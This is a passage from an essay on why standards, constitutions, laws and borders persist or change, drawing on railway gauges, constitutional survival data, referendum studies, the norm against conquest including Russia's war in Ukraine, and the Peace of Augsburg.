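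If retraining takes 100 hours, a typist who ends up 10 per cent faster must type for about 1,000 hours to make up the lost time, and one who ends up 2 per cent faster must type for 5,000. Most experienced typists are therefore probably right not to switch, even though a computer can now change layouts for free. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, but they will find QWERTY on almost every keyboard they borrow. This looks like a mild case of second-degree path dependence.

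### Standards that people changed and standards that stayed

QWERTY has never faced a serious attempt to move everyone at once. Other standards have, with varying results:

| Standard | Cost of switching | Who coordinated it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railway gauge in the US South | About $39 a mile in materials, plus labour | A cartel of railways and steamship lines | Changed over 36 hours in 1886 |
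| Driving side in Sweden | About 630 million kronor | The national government | Changed in one night in 1967, after four years of preparation |
| Small British coal wagons | New wagons and infrastructure, plus compensation to owners | Nobody, until nationalisation | Replaced only after the Second World War |
| Railway gauge in Spain | An estimated $5 billion | The state could, but has not | Most of the old network unconverted |
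| Internet addresses (IPv4 to IPv6) | Running both systems side by side | Nobody with power to compel | About half complete after thirty years |

The South's five-foot railway gauge began with the engineer Horatio Allen, who chose it around 1830 for a line from Charleston, and by 1861 more than 7,000 miles of southern track had the same width, according to Invention & Technology's *One Gauge*. Other regions made their own choices, and *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* counts nine gauge regions in the 1860s. A train starting from a typical point could then reach only about 18 per cent of the North American network without meeting a different gauge, compared with 90 per cent by 1890.

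Railways in the South made this change by stopping their trains and narrowing 13,000 miles of track between 31 May and 1 June 1886, according to Gross (2019), *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*. *The Days They Changed the Gauge* explains that crews had already hammered in spikes at the new width, so they had to move only one rail. The Louisville & Nashville hired 8,000 men to convert 2,000 miles in a day, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. Accounts from two of the railways, reprinted in Chest of Books' *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 5*, put materials at $43 and $34 per mile of track. At the average of those figures, materials for all 13,000 miles would have cost about half a million dollars.

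The railways could act together because they already belonged to a price-fixing cartel, which denied through traffic to companies that refused to join. Gross argues that the cartel gave its members a place to agree on the change and, by keeping prices up, a way to recover its cost. Freight rates did not fall.

The new southern gauge was four feet nine inches, close enough to the northern standard of four feet eight and a half for trains to run on both. The northern standard was an early accident. George Stephenson used it on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway because he knew it from the coal tramways, while his rivals for the contract wanted five feet six. Puffert finds that wherever countries have settled on a single gauge, they have settled on one of the earliest. Railways have coordinated to convert minority gauges to the majority gauge, but the whole world has never switched to the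 broader gauge that many engineers would now choose.

Sweden also changed its driving side to match its neighbours. Swedes drove on the left, though people in Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had their steering wheels on the left. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent voted against switching. Parliament decided on the change anyway in 1963, and before dawn on 3 September 1967 the drivers on the road stopped, crossed to the other side and waited for the signal to go on. No driver could safely have switched alone, and a gradual transition would have caused many crashes.

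Britain's coal wagons show what can happen when costs and benefits fall on different people. The wagons were small and antiquated, and many belonged to the collieries rather than the railways. Puffert reports one historian's estimate that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and returned about 24 per cent a year to society. Another historian has defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries. If the estimate is right, this may be the kind of third-degree path dependence that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted anyone could find. The railways had to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate their owners, and they would have saved little until most of the wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced once the state owned both the railways and the mines.

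Having one body in charge isn't always enough to change a standard. Spain's government could order its existing rail network converted to the standard gauge, but it has put this off because of the estimated cost. Instead, it has built most of its high-speed lines to that gauge.

The internet has no central authority that can order a switch to a new standard. Its original addressing system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and engineers published a much larger replacement, IPv6, in 1995. The two can't communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 early must keep IPv4 running to reach everyone else. Techniques that let many devices share one address have also made the shortage bearable. In late 2025, a little under half of Google's users connected over IPv6. The US Defense Department moved the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, to new protocols on a fixed date, 1 January 1983.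 It controlled the network, which then had only a few hundred computers.

Standards of this kind need no enforcer, because each user has a reason to conform as long as the others do. For the same reason, anyone who can get all the users to switch together could replace the standard, if the change is worth its cost.

### Standards set early in AI

AI developers are now settling on conventions. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about six months. Each tool built for the protocol makes it more useful to the next developer. A convention like this could last for decades after something better exists, and its designers can't know today which design would work best.

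Technical standards for AI are unlikely to be locked in permanently. A few companies make the leading models, and they could agree on a changeover date, as railways in the southern United States did when they changed gauge in 1886. QWERTY survived largely because typists were expensive to retrain, whereas a developer can update all the models it hosts at once, and AI may also make the surrounding software cheaper to rewrite. If control over AI became more concentrated, its technical standards would be even easier to change. Political arrangements could become harder to change, however, since a body powerful enough to move everyone to a new standard may also be powerful enough to prevent its own replacement.

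The standards most likely to resist change are those that give somebody an advantage. Few people care about the width of a railway track itself, but the owners of Britain's coal wagons had legal rights that made the wagons expensive to replace. A standard that determined whose instructions an AI system obeys, or who may inspect it, would have beneficiaries with much more to lose. They might block a change even if it were cheap and everyone else agreed to it.

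## Constitutions and laws

No one has to enforce a railway gauge, because hardly any railway gains by departing from it alone. But constitutions restrict presidents and generals, who may gain a great deal by breaking them, so drafters try to make constitutions hard to change or ignore.

### What protects a written constitution

The most direct protection is a difficult amendment procedure. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) describes the Norwegian procedure, in which one parliament proposes a change and another, elected later, must approve it by a two-thirds majority. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block it. A threshold can also protect a particular group. Myanmar's 2008 constitution requires more than three-quarters of the legislature to approve an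 amendment, and it lets the army appoint a quarter of the members.

Courts can strike down laws and decrees that violate the constitution, but they depend on others to carry out their rulings. Elkins and colleagues describe judges as "long on right but short on might". A constitution can also last where courts lack the power to strike down legislation. The Dutch constitution dates from 1815, even though Dutch courts cannot review whether acts of parliament are constitutional (Ginsburg and Melton 2015, *The Netherlands Constitution*).

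Neither a voting threshold nor a court can physically stop a president who has the army's support. Elkins and colleagues argue that constitutions get their force from a shared expectation that citizens and officials will resist a breach. Suppose joining a protest leaves a citizen 5 units better off than staying at home if enough others join, and 20 units worse off if they don't. She should join only if she thinks there is at least an 80 per cent chance that enough others will. A written rule against a third term makes a violation obvious to everyone, which raises each person's estimate of that chance. A president who expects protests for this reason may never try to stay for a third term.

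Elkins and colleagues liken the citizens' problem to the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs they describe fit a coordination game better. Citizens do best if they all resist and worst if they resist alone, so what each should do depends on what she expects of the rest. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a written rule would achieve nothing, because each citizen would do better to stay at home whatever the others did.

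People are also more likely to defend a constitution that they know and respect. Mexico's 1917 constitution limits presidents to a single term, and no president has got round that limit. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, but he declared it void when it was only three years old, and few people defended it. Americans revere their national constitution but favour continually revising their state constitutions, according to *Measuring and Manipulating Constitutional Evaluations in the States*.

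### The ambitious executive

In their 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements of constitutions to a decision by the head of the executive. Their model has four steps:

1. A war, a crisis or an expiring term makes the constitution's limits more costly to the executive. This step is optional, since she may want more power anyway.
2. She decides whether to break the limits.
3. If she does, she can work within the constitution, by amending it or getting a favourable interpretation, or outside it, by replacing or suspending it.
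4. Others give in or punish her. She makes her earlier choices with their likely response in mind.

Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through their legislatures, so they had their countries' constitutions replaced, in 1993 and 1999. The new constitutions allowed presidents more time in office. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia also wanted more time in office, but they had enough support to amend their constitutions and run again. All five countries loosened their term limits, but only Peru and Venezuela count as cases in which a constitution ended.

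### How long constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues left the United Kingdom out of the list of constitutions they compiled in 2007. They count a document as a constitution if it calls itself one (or a "fundamental" or "basic" law), if its provisions make it the highest law, or if it establishes or suspends an executive or legislature. They treat a change that bypasses the existing amendment procedure as a replacement, so the US Constitution counts as replacing the Articles of Confederation, whose procedure the founders ignored.

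By the end of 2006, countries had replaced 518 of the listed constitutions and formally suspended another 82. The mean lifespan was 17 years, and about 7 per cent lasted less than two years. Countries also replaced some very old constitutions, as Sweden did in 1974 after 165 years.

Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, his estimate of how long it took for a majority of the adults alive at any one time to die. Even without expiry clauses, constitutions have had a half-life of eighteen or nineteen years, which is close to the limit he proposed.

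A coup roughly doubled the yearly risk that a constitution would end, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Orderly changes of leader were associated with a slightly lower risk. Even after adjustment for the model's other factors, constitutions written since 1945 have faced about 1.7 times the risk of those written before 1919. More than half of constitutions survived major shocks of this kind, so Elkins and colleagues looked for features of the texts that might have helped them survive.

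### Does easy amendment prolong a constitution's life?

The biggest difference Elkins and colleagues found was in ease of amendment. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of reaching age fifty, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If the ratio between their yearly risks of ending is the same at every age, the constitution that is harder to amend faces nearly six times the risk. Constitutions that gave courts the power to review laws had a yearly risk about 43 per cent lower than others. Elkins and colleagues had expected this because courts can adapt an old text to new conditions by reinterpreting it.

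The explanation is plausible because a government that can get what it needs through an amendment has less reason to replace the whole constitution. Bolivia's 1828 constitution ruled this out by forbidding any amendment for ten years.

The 70 and 13 per cent figures depend on an estimate of how easy each constitution was to amend. Elkins and colleagues estimated how well features of the amendment procedure, such as the number of bodies that must agree, predicted amendments, and then scored each constitution on its procedure alone. They could not simply count amendments, because the conditions that lead to many amendments may also lead to replacements. When Ginsburg and Melton returned to the question in 2015 with 790 constitutions, they found that no feature of the procedure significantly predicted how often countries made amendments. They argued that a country's "amendment culture" was a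 better predictor, according to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*.

This makes the flexibility finding a much weaker basis for advising drafters. Countries whose politicians are used to compromise may both amend their constitutions readily and keep them for a long time, whatever the amendment procedure.

Scholars also disagree about which constitutions are rigid. The same article compares a ranking by Astrid Lorenz, who put Belgium's constitution first, with one by Arend Lijphart, whose top group doesn't include Belgium. The constitutions they rank as hardest to amend come from seven of the fourteen countries where, according to Ginsburg and Melton, a constitution has lasted a century. This shows that a rigid constitution can last a long time. It isn't evidence that rigidity helps, because both rankings cover mostly established democracies, where constitutions tend to last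 longer anyway.

The 2009 book expanded the dataset to 935 constitutions and still treated flexibility as an advantage, though the benefit seems to disappear if amending the constitution is as easy as passing an ordinary law. The book also broadened the theory from a single ambitious executive to all the parties to the original bargain, who weigh amending the constitution against starting again.

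Two other features, inclusion and detail, became central to the theory. Inclusion is how far the public takes part in making the constitution and in political life under it. The book estimates a life expectancy of 14 years for the least inclusive constitutions and 69 for the most inclusive. The 2007 study predicted that long, specific constitutions would be more fragile, but found that they lasted slightly longer. The book suggests that this is because the parties have to reach agreement to write down details, and because the details give interest groups promises they will want to protect.

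The US Constitution has lasted despite scoring poorly on all three features. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2009) compares it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122.

### When the text survives and the content changes

Norway's constitution is the second-oldest in the world still in force, but its survival did not preserve the political order of 1814. Norwegian scholars have counted 316 amendments to it. The original text barred Jews from entering the country, limited the vote mostly to property holders and civil servants, and required public officials to be Lutherans. Norway admitted Jews in 1851 and Jesuits in 1956, gave the vote to all adults over 25 in 1913, and removed the last religious requirement for members of the government in 2012. Power also passed from the king to parliament.

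The Dutch changed their constitution less often but more drastically. They altered 114 provisions in 1848, so many that some scholars treat the result as a new constitution, which would mean the 1815 constitution lasted only 33 years. By Ginsburg and Melton's count, 148 articles of the Dutch constitution leave decisions to ordinary legislation, which gives later parliaments less reason to amend it.

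A way of governing can persist even when the constitution changes. Elkins and colleagues count 29 constitutions in the Dominican Republic since 1844, most of which did little to change an authoritarian pattern of government.

Flexible constitutions preserve the requirement that each change go through the existing procedure, which can matter in a crisis. When Germany invaded Norway in 1940 and demanded that King Haakon VII recognise a puppet government, he refused and said he would abdicate if his lawful cabinet advised him to accept. But a procedure that later generations can use to rewrite nearly everything doesn't lock in the founders' choices. Norway is therefore better evidence that the future stays open than that early power-holders can settle it.

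### Unamendable clauses

Some drafters have tried to make particular provisions unamendable. Norway's 1814 constitution prohibited amendments that alter its "spirit". Such clauses have become more common since the Second World War, and some courts have imposed similar limits without an explicit clause. In 1973 India's Supreme Court held that parliament could not use its amending power to destroy the constitution's basic structure.

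Some well-known clauses have had very different fates:

| Clause | What it put out of reach | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1789 | A federal ban on importing slaves before 1808 | Held until it expired |
| United States, 1789 | A state's equal vote in the Senate, unless it consents | Still in force |
| Norway, 1814 | The constitution's "spirit" | Still in force, through hundreds of amendments |
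| Bolivia, 1828 | Any amendment before 1838 | Bolivia adopted a new constitution in 1831 |
| France, 1884 | The republican form of government | Parliament gave Marshal Pétain full powers in 1940; France restored the clause in 1946 |
| Germany, 1949 | Human dignity, democracy and federalism | Still in force |
| Honduras, 1982 | The ban on presidential re-election | The Supreme Court set it aside in 2015 |
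| Tunisia, 2014 | The two-term limit on presidents, among other things | President Saied brought in a new constitution in 2022 |

These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they can't provide a failure rate, but they do show how such clauses fail. An unamendable clause blocks amendment but doesn't prevent replacement of the whole constitution, and in the model of the ambitious executive it may even encourage replacement by removing the alternative. The clause can therefore last no longer than the constitution that contains it, unless the drafters of the next one copy it, as the French did in 1946.

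Most of the clauses that survived belong to countries where no recent leader has had both the wish and the power to discard the constitution. Norway's clause lasted partly because its wording was vague enough to allow a change from royal to parliamentary government. It is hard to find a case where the clause itself clearly stopped someone who could otherwise have taken over.

### Close referendums in American states

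Ordinary laws have much less formal protection than constitutions, but some still last a long time. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 policies voted on in close referendums in US states from 1900 onwards, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*.

Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, so simply comparing policies that passed with policies that failed would be misleading. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, comparing proposals that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Whether a proposal gets 50.5 or 49.5 per cent of the vote is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups should be similar in other ways. If more of the policies that narrowly passed are in force decades later, the vote itself is the likely cause.

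Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force by more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years. After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. This comparison directly estimates counterfactual persistence, which a survival curve for constitutions can't do.

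Many of the defeated policies passed within the first few years or decades, after which the gap closed more slowly. A gap that shrank at a constant percentage rate from 100 points to 40 over a century would have a half-life of about 76 years and would reach 16 points after two centuries. Because the decline slowed, Freitas-Groff expects considerably more than 16 points to remain.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) used a similar design to study local votes on land conservation. Places where a proposal narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one narrowly passed, and to approve about 0.28 more. So advocates often reverse a defeat, but if each additional approval made up for one earlier failure, these approvals would close only about 28% of the original gap.

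### Persistence through neglect

Freitas-Groff attributes the lasting effect to low salience, meaning people stop paying attention to an issue. A proposal usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is especially high. Interest then falls towards its normal level, and few politicians or campaigners want to spend time reopening the question. The policy may therefore stay in force, or remain unadopted, even if voters would now decide differently.

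Coate and Morris's *Policy Persistence* offers a different explanation. People who benefit from a policy make decisions that rely on it, and so become willing to pay more to keep it. For example, a subsidy might lead farmers to buy equipment that is useful only for the subsidised crop. Policies would then become entrenched by creating their own supporters, much as QWERTY gained support from typists who had invested in learning it.

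Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies built up support in this way. Policies that affected more people directly, or that received more news coverage before the campaign, had less persistent effects, which fits the salience explanation better. But beneficiaries' investments are hard to rule out for every kind of policy, and both processes could operate in some cases.

The hundred-year figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it rests only on votes from the early twentieth century. Close votes may not be representative either. In a simulation in a later version of the paper, Freitas-Groff found that the effect after a century was about 25 per cent smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support, since such policies would probably have passed eventually. Persistence also seems weaker where politicians can bargain over the details. In Congress, failed proposals often passed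 later in a weaker form.

He found broadly similar persistence in smaller samples of legislation and of referendums outside the United States. The effect was no smaller for policies with a large impact, so laws don't seem to last only because they are trivial.

### Why ordinary laws can outlast constitutions

A constitution determines who holds power and for how long, so anyone who wants more power has a reason to change it. A new regime also has a symbolic reason to replace it. The regime has much less reason to rewrite the rules on inheritance or land conservation, most of which it needs to keep the country running. France has kept the Civil Code of 1804, with many amendments, through two empires, a restored monarchy and four republics.

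Some of the gap in durability comes from how researchers measure it. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as ended when a country replaces the whole document, even if many of its provisions reappear in the next one. Freitas-Groff asks whether a particular policy, or a version of it, is in force. The American states he studied also had no coups or foreign occupations over the period, while the constitutional data includes countries that had several of each. A fair comparison would follow individual constitutional provisions and individual laws in the same countries, and would probably find a smaller difference.

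Formal entrenchment is a poor guide to how long a rule will last. A president who wants to stay in office can get rid of even a heavily protected term limit within a few years, and a state law with no special protection can last a century because nobody gets round to repealing it.

Advanced AI could make laws less likely to persist through neglect. An AI system could search all of a state's laws for rules that voters no longer want and draft the repeals with little human effort, although legislators would still have to find time to vote on them. Interest groups could use the same systems to watch for threats to old laws that benefit them, so repeals would not necessarily become more common.

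## State borders and the norm against conquest

Portugal's border with Spain still runs almost where the Treaty of Alcañices put it in 1297, and most African borders have not moved since independence. Old laws often survive because nobody bothers to repeal them, but neglect can't explain why borders last, since a country could gain land, people and mines by pushing its border outward.

### What holds a border in place

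Suppose two countries dispute a strip of land 100 kilometres wide, and each kilometre is worth 1 unit to either of them. If they went to war, each side would lose 15 units by fighting, and the winner would take the whole strip. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth 50 − 15 = 35 units to each. Both would therefore do at least as well by agreeing to any border that gives each side at least 35 kilometres, and these borders fall within a band 30 kilometres wide.

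An existing border is a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. If one country proposes moving the border by five kilometres, the other has to wonder whether the demands would stop there, so both may keep to a border that neither would have drawn.

The border can also survive a shift in power. If one country's chance of winning rises to 60 per cent, war is worth 45 units to it, still less than the 50 it has from a border down the middle. It gains by attacking only once its chance passes 65 per cent. If war cost 5 units instead of 15, a chance above 55 per cent would be enough.

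Moving a border also gets harder with time. Each government registers land, collects taxes and runs schools right up to the line, so even a small change leaves some people with different courts and a different currency. Neighbours sign treaties that recognise the border, and it can remain valid after the treaty ends. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that a 1955 treaty boundary between Libya and Chad would stand whether or not the treaty was still in force. Libya withdrew its troops from the disputed strip within months.

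Outsiders may also punish a seizure of territory, as a US-led coalition did when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. A clear border helps them because it makes a violation obvious. Goettlich (2025) reports in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* that in the 1880s the chief British commissioner for the Afghan boundary argued that a vague frontier let any ambitious officer start a war. The commissioner argued that Russia would cross a marked frontier only when it was ready to fight.

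### Uti possidetis

Under the rule of *uti possidetis* (Latin for "as you possess"), a newly independent state keeps as its borders the administrative lines that its former rulers drew.

In the nineteenth century, the republics that broke away from Spain generally adopted the colonial lines as their borders, using those of 1810 in South America and 1821 in Central America. Spain had mapped many of these lines badly, because a vague boundary between two of its own provinces had done little harm. Ecuador and Peru did not settle their border until 1998. African governments made a similar choice in Cairo in 1964, when the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect the borders that existed at independence. Morocco and Somalia, which both claimed land beyond their borders, objected. Even the secessions that succeeded have mostly followed older lines. Eritrea took the boundary of the former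 Italian colony in 1993, and South Sudan took an internal Sudanese boundary in 2011.

Colonial officials had often drawn these borders with little knowledge of who lived there. But any attempt to redraw them by language or ethnicity would have reopened every border at once, with no obvious place to stop.

Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, found that new borders drawn along existing administrative lines led to fewer disputes than other new borders, and that those disputes were much less likely to turn violent. Abramson and Carter (2016), in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, mapped European boundaries from before the French Revolution and found that states later made more territorial claims along those that had stopped being borders.

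The two findings are consistent because an old line is a focal point whether or not it is the current border. A border that follows the old line is therefore more stable, while one that doesn't attracts claims. Neither study can rule out that old lines ran along rivers or language boundaries that would have mattered anyway.

Crimea shows how a minor decision can later determine an international border. In 1954 the Soviet leadership transferred Crimea from the Russian republic to the Ukrainian one, which made little practical difference while both belonged to the same state. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its republics became countries with their existing borders, so Crimea went to Ukraine. Without the transfer, the same rule would almost certainly have left Crimea in Russia. The pre-1954 boundary also gave Russian nationalists a precedent for demanding Crimea back.

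### The decline of conquest after 1945

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, found that about 80 per cent of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945 redistributed territory, compared with 30 per cent of those between 1946 and 2000. He attributed the decline to a norm that states should not use force to change borders. Versions of this norm became law in the League of Nations Covenant and later the UN Charter. On Zacher's account, it grew strong enough that successful conquest had practically ceased by the mid-1970s.

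Fazal's *State Death* counts 66 deaths among the 207 states that existed at some point after 1816. About fifty were violent, and almost all of those occurred before 1945. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, so Germany's occupation of Poland counts even though Poland was later restored. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most vulnerable. Fazal attributes the decline in violent deaths after 1945 largely to the United States, which backed a norm against conquest, and she warns that such deaths could become common again if American power or preferences shifted.

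In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, Lemke (2025) tested this explanation on the developing world. His data include "territorial contenders", which control land and people but lack diplomatic recognition. Gleditsch, in a review, gives Somaliland as an example. Lemke found that death became less likely after 1945 for the contenders, but not for sovereign states in the developing world.

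This result is awkward for the norm, which is supposed to protect recognised states. If the earlier finding disappears when researchers exclude the developed world, it may largely reflect the end of major wars in Europe. But a smaller sample contains fewer state deaths, which makes a real effect harder to detect, so Lemke's result weakens the case for the norm without refuting it. In the same book, Lemke finds that strong states were no less likely to die than weak ones, and that states that won conflicts did not survive longer.

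### Small seizures and the decline of war

In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected new data on conquest attempts, including those that never led to war. Attempts to conquer entire states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. His 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and reaches the same conclusion, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

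The method of conquest has also changed since 1945. Before then, states often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Today they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war, a strategy known as the fait accompli. Attackers have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

Suddenly seizing two kilometres of the disputed strip can work because the other country loses 2 units by accepting the seizure and 15 by fighting a war over it. But accepting every small loss may invite more, so countries sometimes fight. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied heights on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India fought for more than two months to get them back.

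Altman argues that conquest declined because war did, not the reverse. If states had come to reject conquest as such, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. States seem instead to avoid aggression that is likely to start a war. A defender of the norm could reply that attackers keep their seizures small precisely because outsiders would punish a large one. These explanations are hard to distinguish using only the number and size of seizures, but Altman's data remove much of the evidence that conquest had nearly ended. Zacher's percentages describe territorial wars, and a successful fait accompli often involves no war.

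In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the material or ethnic value of land mostly fails to explain seizures since 1945. They suggest that military officers often take territory to win promotion or political office, especially where the army has a lot of political power. A border can therefore be at risk even when moving it would benefit the attacking country as a whole very little.

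### Restraint among empires

Goettlich also disputes the usual account, arguing that limits on conquest are much older than 1945. Between 1815 and 1914, European states fought eighteen wars within Europe but never conquered territory from one another's established colonies. In the previous century, competition over colonies had accounted for 14 per cent of the wars between them.

He attributes this to a code shared by European governments. They recognised one another as "civilised", agreed on precise boundaries between their colonies, and treated crossing one as a cause for war. Inside Europe, nationalists could justify a war by claiming land where their own people lived, but few Europeans thought that argument applied in Africa or Asia. The code did not protect the people being colonised, or the Ottoman Empire, from which Italy took Tripolitania in 1911.

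Because there were no conquests to study, Goettlich examines near misses. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh, in territory whose boundary Russia and Britain had defined only vaguely. Britain controlled Afghanistan's foreign relations and came close to war. But a joint boundary commission kept working throughout the crisis, and Russia eventually gave up other land to keep Panjdeh. In 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, ahead of a much larger Anglo-Egyptian force. Both governments argued at length that Fashoda was legally theirs, and then France withdrew.

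The legal arguments suggest that neither government felt free to claim a right to the other's land. France's withdrawal is weaker evidence, because a country facing overwhelming force would probably have backed down under any code. Panjdeh also closely resembles Altman's small seizures, since local officers probably acted without orders, and Russia kept the territory.

Goettlich considers whether the code against conquest held only because Europe was at peace. He answers that some colonial powers did fight one another, as in the Crimean War, and that colonial quarrels had regularly caused wars before 1815. But he concedes that no two states with an active colonial rivalry went to war between 1815 and 1914, and that some conquest would probably have occurred if they had. The code lasted for a century while the great powers were mostly willing to keep it. In 1914 some colonial officials and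 settlers in Africa tried to keep their colonies neutral, but they failed, mainly because London opposed neutrality.

### Ukraine

Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, annexed Crimea in 2014, and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. That September it declared four more regions annexed, none of which it fully controlled. In an essay written after the invasion, Fazal called it the most threatening test of the norm against conquest since the Second World War.

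Within a month of the invasion, Russia held about 27 per cent of Ukraine. By November 2026 it held 19 to 20 per cent, roughly 120,000 square kilometres, according to American research groups cited by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix in *俄控制乌克兰领土降至20%* (2026). The front has hardly moved this year. Russian forces gained less than 20 square kilometres in November, according to the Slovak channel ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026).

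The talks have not settled where the border will run. In October an American plan proposed a demilitarised zone in Donbas, which consists of the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. Under the plan, Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in return for investment and European Union membership, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). Kyiv refused to surrender territory. When negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, Russia still demanded the part of Donetsk it had not captured, Zoria reported in *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (2026). President Zelensky then said the United States had suggested that Ukraine cede Donbas in exchange for NATO membership, according to The Irish Times' *US suggested idea of Ukraine ceding Donbas for membership of Nato* (2026).

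On 4 December, five European governments, Ukraine, the EU and NATO called on Russia to agree a date for further negotiations (Prime Minister's Office, *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation*, 2026). Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that no date had been set.

How well the norm protects a country depends a great deal on who attacks it. Iraq broke the norm by invading Kuwait in 1990 and lost everything it had taken within seven months. But Russia has nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, so Ukraine's supporters have sent weapons and imposed sanctions instead of fighting.

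The norm also depends on what its enforcers want. The United States did more than any other country to establish the modern rule, but its envoys have now discussed trading away Ukrainian land. Goettlich describes the United States under President Trump as the only major state that conspicuously fails to invoke territorial integrity as a general principle. This is close to the shift in preferences that Fazal warned about in *State Death*. The universal norm is only about eighty years old, and the United States has been the strongest power throughout, so there is no historical evidence of how the norm would fare without American support.

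The norm has still had some effect. In October 2022, 143 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's annexations, and five voted against. Russia has failed to conquer all of Ukraine, though this is mostly because of Ukraine's army and its supporters' weapons, and European governments had reasons besides the norm to fear a Russian victory.

A ceasefire line could last a long time even if nobody recognised it. The line dividing Korea has held since the 1953 armistice without a peace treaty. Ukraine's front is an obvious line for a similar armistice because it has been so stable, whereas Russia demands that Ukraine hand over land that Russia has been unable to take.

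Formal recognition of Russia's gains would damage the norm more. Goettlich thinks it would weaken the absolute ban on conquest but leave other limits in place. For instance, Russia appeals partly to self-determination, which would be a weak justification for invading Mongolia, where few Russians live. But that limit is loose, because many countries have, or could claim to have, some of their own people across a border.

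### Fixed lines and changing governments

A border determines very little about how people live inside it, even if it never moves. Since 1900, Portugal has been a monarchy, a republic, a dictatorship and a democracy, with no change to its border with Spain. Borders persist as lines, which had almost no political content in the first place. The Dutch constitution is different because it did have political content, which changed in the drastic revision of 1848 even though the constitution survived as a legal document.

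Outside powers can still change a country by replacing its government rather than taking its land. In 2003 the United States overthrew Iraq's government and occupied the country without annexing any of it. Goettlich cites Fazal's argument that the norm against conquest has encouraged such regime change, since a powerful state that can't take a neighbour's land can still replace its rulers.

Fixed borders can protect bad government too. In *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors*, Atzili (2012) argues that they help weak states stay weak, because a government that no longer fears conquest has less need to build a competent army and tax system. Before 1945, a stronger neighbour might have absorbed such a state.

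A permanent map would mainly fix the number of independent governments and whom each ruled. That could matter a great deal in the long run, because it would be hard for any one state to take over a world of many secure states. If AI enforced treaties reliably, or made defence much easier than attack, borders might become firmer than they have ever been. Each government would then be safer from its neighbours, but its own generals and voters could still remove it.

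## Religious settlements in the Holy Roman Empire

The Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of more than a thousand principalities, bishoprics and self-governing cities under an elected emperor. After Martin Luther challenged the Catholic Church in 1517, many of the Empire's rulers turned Protestant, and the two sides went to war. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each ruler choose his territory's religion, so a border could determine which church people had to attend. The Peace of Westphalia (1648) largely took that choice away by tying each territory's religion to what it had been in 1624.

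### The Peace of Augsburg

The main terms appear in German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*:

1. A ruler could establish either Catholic or Lutheran worship in his lands, and no other ruler could attack him for it. Lawyers later summed this up as *cuius regio, eius religio* ("whose realm, his religion").
2. Subjects who objected could sell their property and leave with their families, once they had paid the customary price for release from serfdom.
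3. A Catholic bishop or abbot who changed his religion had to give up his office and the lands that went with it, and a Catholic would succeed him.
4. Protestant rulers could keep most of the church property they had taken by 1552.
5. Cities where both faiths already worshipped had to go on allowing both.
6. The peace protected nobody else, which left out the Calvinists (also called the Reformed), who followed the Geneva reformer Jean Calvin.

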